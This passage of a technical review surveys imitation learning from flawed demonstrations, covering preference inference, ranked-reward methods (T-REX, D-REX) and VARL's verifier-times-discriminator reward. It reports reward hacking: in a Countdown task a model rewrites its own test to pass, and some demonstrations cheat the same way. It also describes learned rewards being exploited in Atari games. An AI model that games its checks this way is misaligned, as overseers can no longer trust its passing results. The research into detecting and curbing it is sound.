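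The simulated data were also unusually easy to sort. When the demonstrations were of mixed skill, the scoring model classified at least 99.9% of the steps correctly before policy training began. The two demonstrator policies probably visited different situations or acted very differently in the same ones. If one person fumbled a grasp and another succeeded at it, their demonstrations would be harder to tell apart. The method's estimates also depend on some steps being certain to be optimal and others certain to be bad, which may not hold for human demonstrations.

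### When people differ in style

The demonstrators in the LEOS-IL experiments all mixed the same two policies, so they differed in skill but not in style. People differ in both, and the chess players in McIlroy-Young and colleagues' study remained easy to identify even among opponents of nearly equal rating.

Suppose two equally good drivers pass an obstacle, one always on the left and the other always on the right. The classifier can identify each driver perfectly from the side they pass on. LEOS-IL's formula then fits perfectly if the first driver has a skill of 1 and the second a skill of 0, so passing on the left scores 1 and passing on the right scores 0. These skill estimates are as far apart as possible, so the check for collapsed values doesn't detect the error.

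The expert's answers would not fix this error. An expert would confirm that passing on the left is good but reject the low score for passing on the right. Reversing the scores would wrongly give the low score to passing on the left instead. The model represents all differences between demonstrators on a single scale of quality, but the difference that best identifies them here, which side they pass on, has nothing to do with quality.

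Developers could first group the demonstrators by style and then estimate skill within each group. They could use InfoGAIL to find candidate groups, or have people label the strategies, as REPRESENT requires. But if everyone who passes on the left also drives too close to the obstacle, a comparison within that group would not distinguish the dangerous distance from the style.

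## Telling a mistake from a preference with outside information

LEOS-IL needed an expert to check a few steps because two opposite sets of scores fit the demonstrations equally well. Any method that infers what people want from what they do has the same problem. A driver who always takes the longer road may enjoy the view or may not know about the shorter one, and a record of the trips fits both explanations.

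### Many goals fit the same behavior

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person with a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behavior. The planner includes the person's biases and skill. An observer sees only the behavior, so every pair of planner and reward function that produces it is a possible explanation.

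Suppose a person can choose only between the good action and the habit H from the worked example, and always chooses H. At least four explanations fit this behavior.

| Explanation | Reward for the good action | Reward for H | How the person chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 0 | 1 | Takes the action with the higher reward |
| Perversity | 1 | 0 | Takes the action with the lower reward |
| Indifference | 0 | 0 | Takes H whatever the rewards are |
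| Mistake | 1 | 0 | Usually takes the better action, but has a habit of taking H here |

A developer who thinks H is wrong wants a method that explains H as a mistake. A discriminator-based reward comes closest to treating H as a preference, because it favors whatever the demonstrators do more often than the policy does.

Watching the person for longer would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. They also apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever policy a machine then adopts, its loss under some reward that fits the behavior would be at least half of the worst possible loss.

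A natural response is to choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation.

1. Every explanation has to reproduce the behavior, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behavior itself.
2. "Preference", "perversity" and "indifference" need only that program and a few more instructions. For "preference", the instructions are to give a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else. These explanations are therefore among the simplest.
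3. Reversing both the reward and the way the person chooses leaves the behavior unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish a goal from its opposite.
4. "Mistake" needs additional information about where the person is biased and how strongly, so its program is probably longer.

The first three steps hold for any programming language that can express these operations briefly. The fourth is a conjecture, which the paper supports with examples of detailed human biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what those people wanted would have to include such details.

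The argument rules out learning goals from behavior and simplicity alone, but it may still be possible to learn them with modest assumptions about people. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few assumptions will be enough to infer the rest from data. They note that people often agree when judging each other's goals and mistakes, and take this as a sign that people share such assumptions.

It seems safe to assume that people have goals and usually choose better actions more often than worse ones. This makes "perversity" and "indifference" implausible as general descriptions of a person. But "preference" and "mistake" both remain plausible, since a generally sensible person could either want H or be wrong about it. To decide between them, developers need information about H itself or about the people who choose it.

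### Known limits on how badly people do

Developers may know roughly how good each demonstrator is without knowing which actions are mistakes. A racing team, for example, has lap times for its professionals and its trainees. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024) study what such knowledge adds to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behavior. They assume that there is one optimal demonstrator and several weaker ones, and that developers know an upper limit on how much worse each weaker one performs.

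Take the choice between the good action and H again, with rewards between 0 and 1. The optimal demonstrator takes the good action, so its reward must be at least as high as that of H. This leaves half of all possible pairs of rewards. Now add a demonstrator who always takes H and who, as the developers know, loses at most 0.1 by doing so. The rewards must then satisfy

0 ≤ r_good − r_H ≤ 0.1,

and only 9.5% of the possible pairs remain. A weaker demonstrator is most informative when they act very differently from the optimal one but do almost as well. The limit shows only that H can't be much worse than the good action. The knowledge that H isn't better comes from the optimal demonstrator.

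Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, remove the need for that person. They give each demonstrator k a limit ε_k and keep every reward function for which

(highest achievable total reward) − (demonstrator k's total reward) ≤ ε_k

holds for all demonstrators. Each new demonstrator adds a condition, so the set of possible rewards can shrink but never grow. The paper proves that this set can come close to the rewards that make the best policy optimal, even if no demonstrator is near that policy. For this, the limits must be close to the demonstrators' true losses, and the demonstrators must between them rule out every reward that is badly wrong.

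Kim and colleagues tested this in a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, using simulated demonstrators who each knew the right action at only one portal. They measured how far the truly optimal policy fell short of the best possible score under the learned reward. The shortfall was 0.389 with one demonstrator and 0.043 with all 20. With a standard method that fits one reward to the pooled behavior, it stayed at about 0.55 regardless of the number of demonstrators.

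They also trained a small language model to score answers to arithmetic problems that required five tools. Each of five simulated demonstrators could use one tool and wrote incorrect calls for the other four. The model scored a correct answer above a nearly correct one 63.7% of the time with one demonstrator and 75.2% of the time with five. The standard method averaged 32.3%, which is worse than guessing.

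The limits alone still allow useless rewards, such as one that gives every action the same value. Kim and colleagues therefore pick the reward that most favors the average demonstrator over a baseline policy that developers believe to be worse. This step can bring back the problem of common mistakes. In the worked example, suppose the rewards for the seven actions add up to one, as in the paper's theory, and the true reward is 1 for the good action. People without the habit then lose 0.05 and people with it lose 0.95.

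Given exactly these limits and the uniform policy as the baseline, the method finds the true reward for the original pool. But if 60% of the demonstrators have the habit, it selects a reward of 0.51 for H and 0.49 for the good action, so a policy that maximized this reward would always choose H. The limits prevent the reward from favoring H by much, but within them the method still favors common behavior. The grid test may have avoided this problem because all the demonstrators had the same destination, so a single reward for reaching it could explain what each of them did.

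The result also depends on who sets the limits. Someone who shares the habit might say that people with it lose at most 0.1. That would rule out the true reward, under which they lose 0.95. When developers don't know the limits, Kim and colleagues suggest tuning them by checking performance, which requires some independent measure of success.

The paper describes another condition that developers can add if they know that one demonstrator does better than another, which amounts to ranking the demonstrators. In the worked example, requiring that people without the habit receive more reward than people with it would exclude every reward that favors H, however common the habit is.

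### Rewards from ranked demonstrations

T-REX (trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation) learns a reward entirely from rankings. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, train a network to give each situation a reward. Let R_i and R_j be the total rewards of two demonstrations, of which j is ranked higher. The loss for this pair is

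−ln [exp(R_j) / (exp(R_i) + exp(R_j))].

The loss is 0.13 if R_j is higher than R_i by 2, and 2.13 if it is lower by 2. This loss again uses the Bradley–Terry formula, but unlike GAD, T-REX needs a judgment of quality for each pair. Confidence labels also contain such judgments, but they only change how much each demonstration counts toward the behavior the policy should match.

A reward learned from a ranking can favor behavior that is better than the best demonstration. Suppose a robot walks one, two and three meters in three demonstrations, and someone ranks them by distance. A reward that increases with distance fits the ranking and would be higher still for ten meters. But a discriminator could easily tell that a ten-meter walk came from the policy, because no demonstration contains one.

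Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on Atari games with 12 demonstrations per game. In most tests the demonstrations came from partly trained policies, but for five games they used recordings of novice human players. The table shows some of the scores.

| Game | Demonstrators | Best demonstration | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Partly trained policies | 32 | 221 |
| Enduro | Partly trained policies | 84 | 587 |
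| Hero | Partly trained policies | 13,235 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | People | 470 | 1,092 |
| Video Pinball | People | 4,210 | 20,000 |
| Ms Pacman | People | 1,360 | 551 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight games with synthetic demonstrations and in three of five with human ones. It failed in games that involve mazes and several objectives. GAIL, trained on demonstrations from the best of the partly trained policies, beat the average demonstration in only one of the eight games. These results are strong, but the researchers ranked the demonstrations by the games' true scores and reported the best of three training runs.

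In a more realistic test, online workers watched pairs of videos of the synthetic demonstrations and chose the better player. Their majority choices agreed with the true scores in 59% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game. T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games, but in Enduro, where agreement was lowest, it scored almost nothing. On a simulated one-legged robot, it tolerated up to about 15% wrong pairs. The researchers made those errors by randomly swapping neighbors in the ranking, so the test is weak evidence of how T-REX handles judges who all make the same mistake. If the judges in the worked example shared the habit, they would rank people with the habit at least as high as the others, and T-REX would learn to reward H.

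A reward learned from rankings can also credit the wrong feature. If the better drivers in a dataset all happen to pass on the left, a reward for passing on the left fits the ranking. Brown and colleagues hid the score display and the number of remaining lives because the network might have learned to read the score. The reward is also frozen before the policy trains on it. In Pong, the learned reward favored long games without a clear winner. In Q*bert, the policy learned a way of scoring that appeared in no demonstration and that it could repeat indefinitely. It scored 32,346, compared with 800 for the best demonstration.

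Kim and colleagues point out that rankings don't help when demonstrators are equally good overall but skilled at different things. In their portal test, for example, no demonstrator was clearly better than the rest.

### Rankings made by adding noise

*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) introduces D-REX (disturbance-based reward extrapolation), which is designed to work without human judges. The method first trains a policy by behavioral cloning. It then runs this clone many times, replacing each action with a random one with probability ε, and varies ε between runs. It ranks runs with less noise above runs with more, and trains a T-REX reward on the ranking.

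D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks when the demonstrations came from partly trained policies. On HalfCheetah, it scored 973, compared with 188 for the demonstration. It did worse than the demonstrations on Pong, and GAIL beat it on Hopper. These figures are again the best of three runs.

The method assumes that more noise means worse performance. Plots for all nine tasks supported this, as performance fell almost steadily when noise increased. *Imitating the Imperfect* warns that the assumption may fail in more complex tasks. Even when the assumption is correct, a systematic error can remain.

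Suppose there are seven actions in every situation. The clone makes the right choice in 80% of situations and has the habit H in the other 20%. According to a formula in the D-REX paper, its overall share of wrong actions is

0.2 · (1 − ε) + ε · 6/7.

This rises from 20% without noise to 86% with fully random actions, so the ranking is correct overall. In the situations where the clone has the habit, however, noise lowers the frequency of H from 100% to 14% and raises that of the good action from zero to 14%. H is therefore most common in the highest-ranked runs, and the reward will tend to favor it.

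The same thing happens if the clone reproduces the whole pool in the original worked example. Noise moves every action's frequency toward 1/7, so any action more common than that in the pool becomes rarer as noise increases. The reward would favor H, at 36%, as well as the good action, at 59%. A discriminator trained against the uniform policy has the same threshold. Random errors fall below it and would get a low reward, so D-REX should correct them well. REPRESENT's noisy trajectories have a similar weakness. Unlike a person's ranking, added noise contains no information about whether H is a mistake.

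### Multiplying the discriminator by a verifier

Outside information can also come from a verifier. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, combine a verifier with a discriminator in a method called VARL (verifiable and adversarial reinforcement learning), from July 2026. The reward is

pass × D,

where pass is 1 if the output passes the check and 0 if it fails. A failing output earns nothing, however much it resembles a demonstration. Among passing outputs, the ones that look most like demonstrations earn the most. In the worked example, a check that rejected H would remove any reward for the habit, even if nearly everyone had it.

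The reward uses D instead of the log density ratio, which can be negative. In the worked example, the good action had a log-ratio reward of −0.52 once the policy was competent. If passing the check earned −0.52 and failing earned zero, the policy would learn to fail. D always lies between 0 and 1, so passing never earns less than failing, and one unusual output can't dominate an update. The discriminator trains only on policy outputs that passed, so it doesn't use capacity on recognizing outputs that earn zero.

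The researchers tested VARL on bug fixing, using about 22,000 faulty Python programs from programming competitions, each with a human-written fix as the demonstration. The verifier ran unit tests, and the discriminator received the problem, the faulty program and the proposed fix. VARL raised the share of correct fixes from 50% to 65%, and its edits were about as small as the human ones.

Training on the verifier alone gave similar accuracy, but the model rewrote whole programs despite instructions not to. Training on the discriminator alone led to small edits and no gain in accuracy. The discriminator had learned from thousands of human fixes what a fix looks like, but not how to tell whether it works.

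In one example from the paper, a program contained two errors, a wrong symbol for powers and a misuse of Python's sorting command. A model trained only to predict human fixes corrected the symbol and left the sorting error. The model trained on the verifier alone replaced the program with a different one, which was also wrong. VARL's model corrected both errors and left the rest of the program almost unchanged.

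### Stories and the length shortcut

For the second test, Damani and colleagues used 25,000 human-written stories posted on Reddit in response to writing prompts. Stories have no unit tests, so the "verifier" was a language model that compared the policy's story with the human one and gave a pass if it preferred the policy's. It therefore judged quality rather than correctness. A stronger model, GPT-5.5, did the final evaluation.

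With VARL, the model's stories won 22% of comparisons against human stories, up from 2%. Training on the judge alone did slightly better, but the stories became very uniform. More than half had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human stories, and about 30% were overwritten, compared with almost none from any other method. VARL's stories stayed much closer to the human ones in tone, style and variety, so the demonstrations helped limit the effects of the judge's preferences.

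The discriminator read only summaries of these stories. Another language model wrote them, covering each story's plot, characters, coherence, style and originality in at most three sentences each. When the researchers gave the discriminator the full stories instead, it relied heavily on length. The length of the policy's stories then swung widely during training, and the policy won fewer comparisons with the human stories, according to the judge used in training.

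The summaries are a feature map, like the eight numbers in PARED, but the prompt also asks the summarizing model to assess how coherent, engaging and original the story is. The discriminator therefore receives that model's assessment of quality along with the content. The comparison shows that summaries work better than raw text, but not how much of the improvement comes from hiding length and how much from adding these assessments.

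### When the demonstrations cheat

The third test is the most revealing because the researchers knew that some demonstrations were bad. The task was a version of Countdown in which the model returns two files, one with its arithmetic solution and one with the test that checks it. The model was instructed not to change the test, but the training reward was based on whatever test it returned, so it could pass by rewriting the test. The demonstrations came from o4-mini, an OpenAI model, which cheated this way in 10% of them.

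The researchers first fine-tuned a small model on these demonstrations. Further training on the verifier alone led it to cheat in more than 96% of its answers. A penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model did not prevent this at any of the strengths they tried. They suggest the penalty failed because it works on one token at a time, and a cheating answer can consist almost entirely of tokens that the fine-tuned model would also have chosen.

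With VARL, cheating fell to 1%. The share of puzzles the model solved without cheating rose from 20% to 60%, nearly as high as with a test the model couldn't change. In this case the flaw was in the verifier, and the demonstrations corrected it.

Performance on this task was much worse when the researchers added the two parts of the reward instead of multiplying them. A cheating answer gets almost no reward from the product if the discriminator assigns a probability near 1 that the policy wrote it, but the sum still gives it a full point for passing. For bug fixing, the choice made little difference.

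Exact matching would not predict a cheating rate of 1%. Both honest and cheating answers pass the flawed check, so any difference in their reward comes from D. The next table shows the reward an ideal discriminator would give if all the demonstrations passed the check and cheating were the only difference it could detect.

| Share of the policy's passing answers that cheat | Reward for cheating | Reward for an honest answer |
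|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.17 | 0.64 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 0.91 | 0.48 |

Above 10%, the reward pushes cheating down. Below 10%, it should push cheating back up, as with the fumbled grasp.

During training, cheating rose briefly around step 30 and then fell to near zero. Damani and colleagues hypothesize that once the policy cheated often, the discriminator learned to treat cheating as a sign that an output came from the policy, which lowered the reward for cheating. This explains the fall from a high rate well and is consistent with the first row of the table, but it doesn't explain why the rate stayed below 10%.

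Several details of the experiment could help explain it:

- Half of the policy answers in each discriminator batch came from a random sample of all the passing answers so far. If more than 19% of those older answers cheated, even an ideal discriminator would still penalize cheating when the current rate was 1%.
- The researchers paused the discriminator's training whenever its accuracy on the latest answers reached 80%. It could therefore have kept an outdated view of cheating for a while.
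- o4-mini may have cheated in a different way from the policy. The discriminator could then have accepted its cheating and rejected the policy's.
- At a rate of 1%, cheating appears in only about 8% of the groups of eight answers that the policy learns from. Training lasted for fewer than 120 steps, so the rate may not have had time to recover.

The model that was only fine-tuned also cheated little, even though it learned from the same demonstrations. Perhaps a small model doesn't easily pick up cheating when one demonstration in ten contains it. The experiment did not separate this explanation from others, and it did not vary the share of demonstrations that contained cheating. The researchers say that VARL won't always prevent cheating, and that it depends on the demonstrations containing the desired behavior. If most of the demonstrations had contained cheating, both parts of the reward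 would have favored it.

### Flaws that pass the check

A verifier removes only the mistakes it tests for. Suppose a check in the worked example rejects the five random errors but accepts H. Against the competent policy, an ideal VARL discriminator would give the good action a reward of 0.37 and H a reward of 0.99. With continued refitting, the policy would settle at the two actions' shares of the passing demonstrations, 62% for the good action and 38% for H. The check would eliminate the random errors but make H slightly more common than it was in the pool.

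Many human flaws are of this kind. A program can pass its unit tests and still be slow, insecure or hard to read, and a solution to a math problem can reach the right answer through a wrong step. Misspelled comments don't affect the tests, so VARL's reward could still favor them, as in the earlier example of experts who type carelessly. In the bug-fixing experiment, the researchers measured whether the programs passed and how much of the code changed, but they did not report whether the model also picked up the programmers' other habits.

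Developers can extend the check, for example with a speed limit or a spell-checker, but they have to know about a flaw before they can test for it. A stricter check can also reject good work. If the tests in a programming task are written only for the most common method, a correct but unusual solution may fail and receive no reward, even when skilled demonstrators prefer it.
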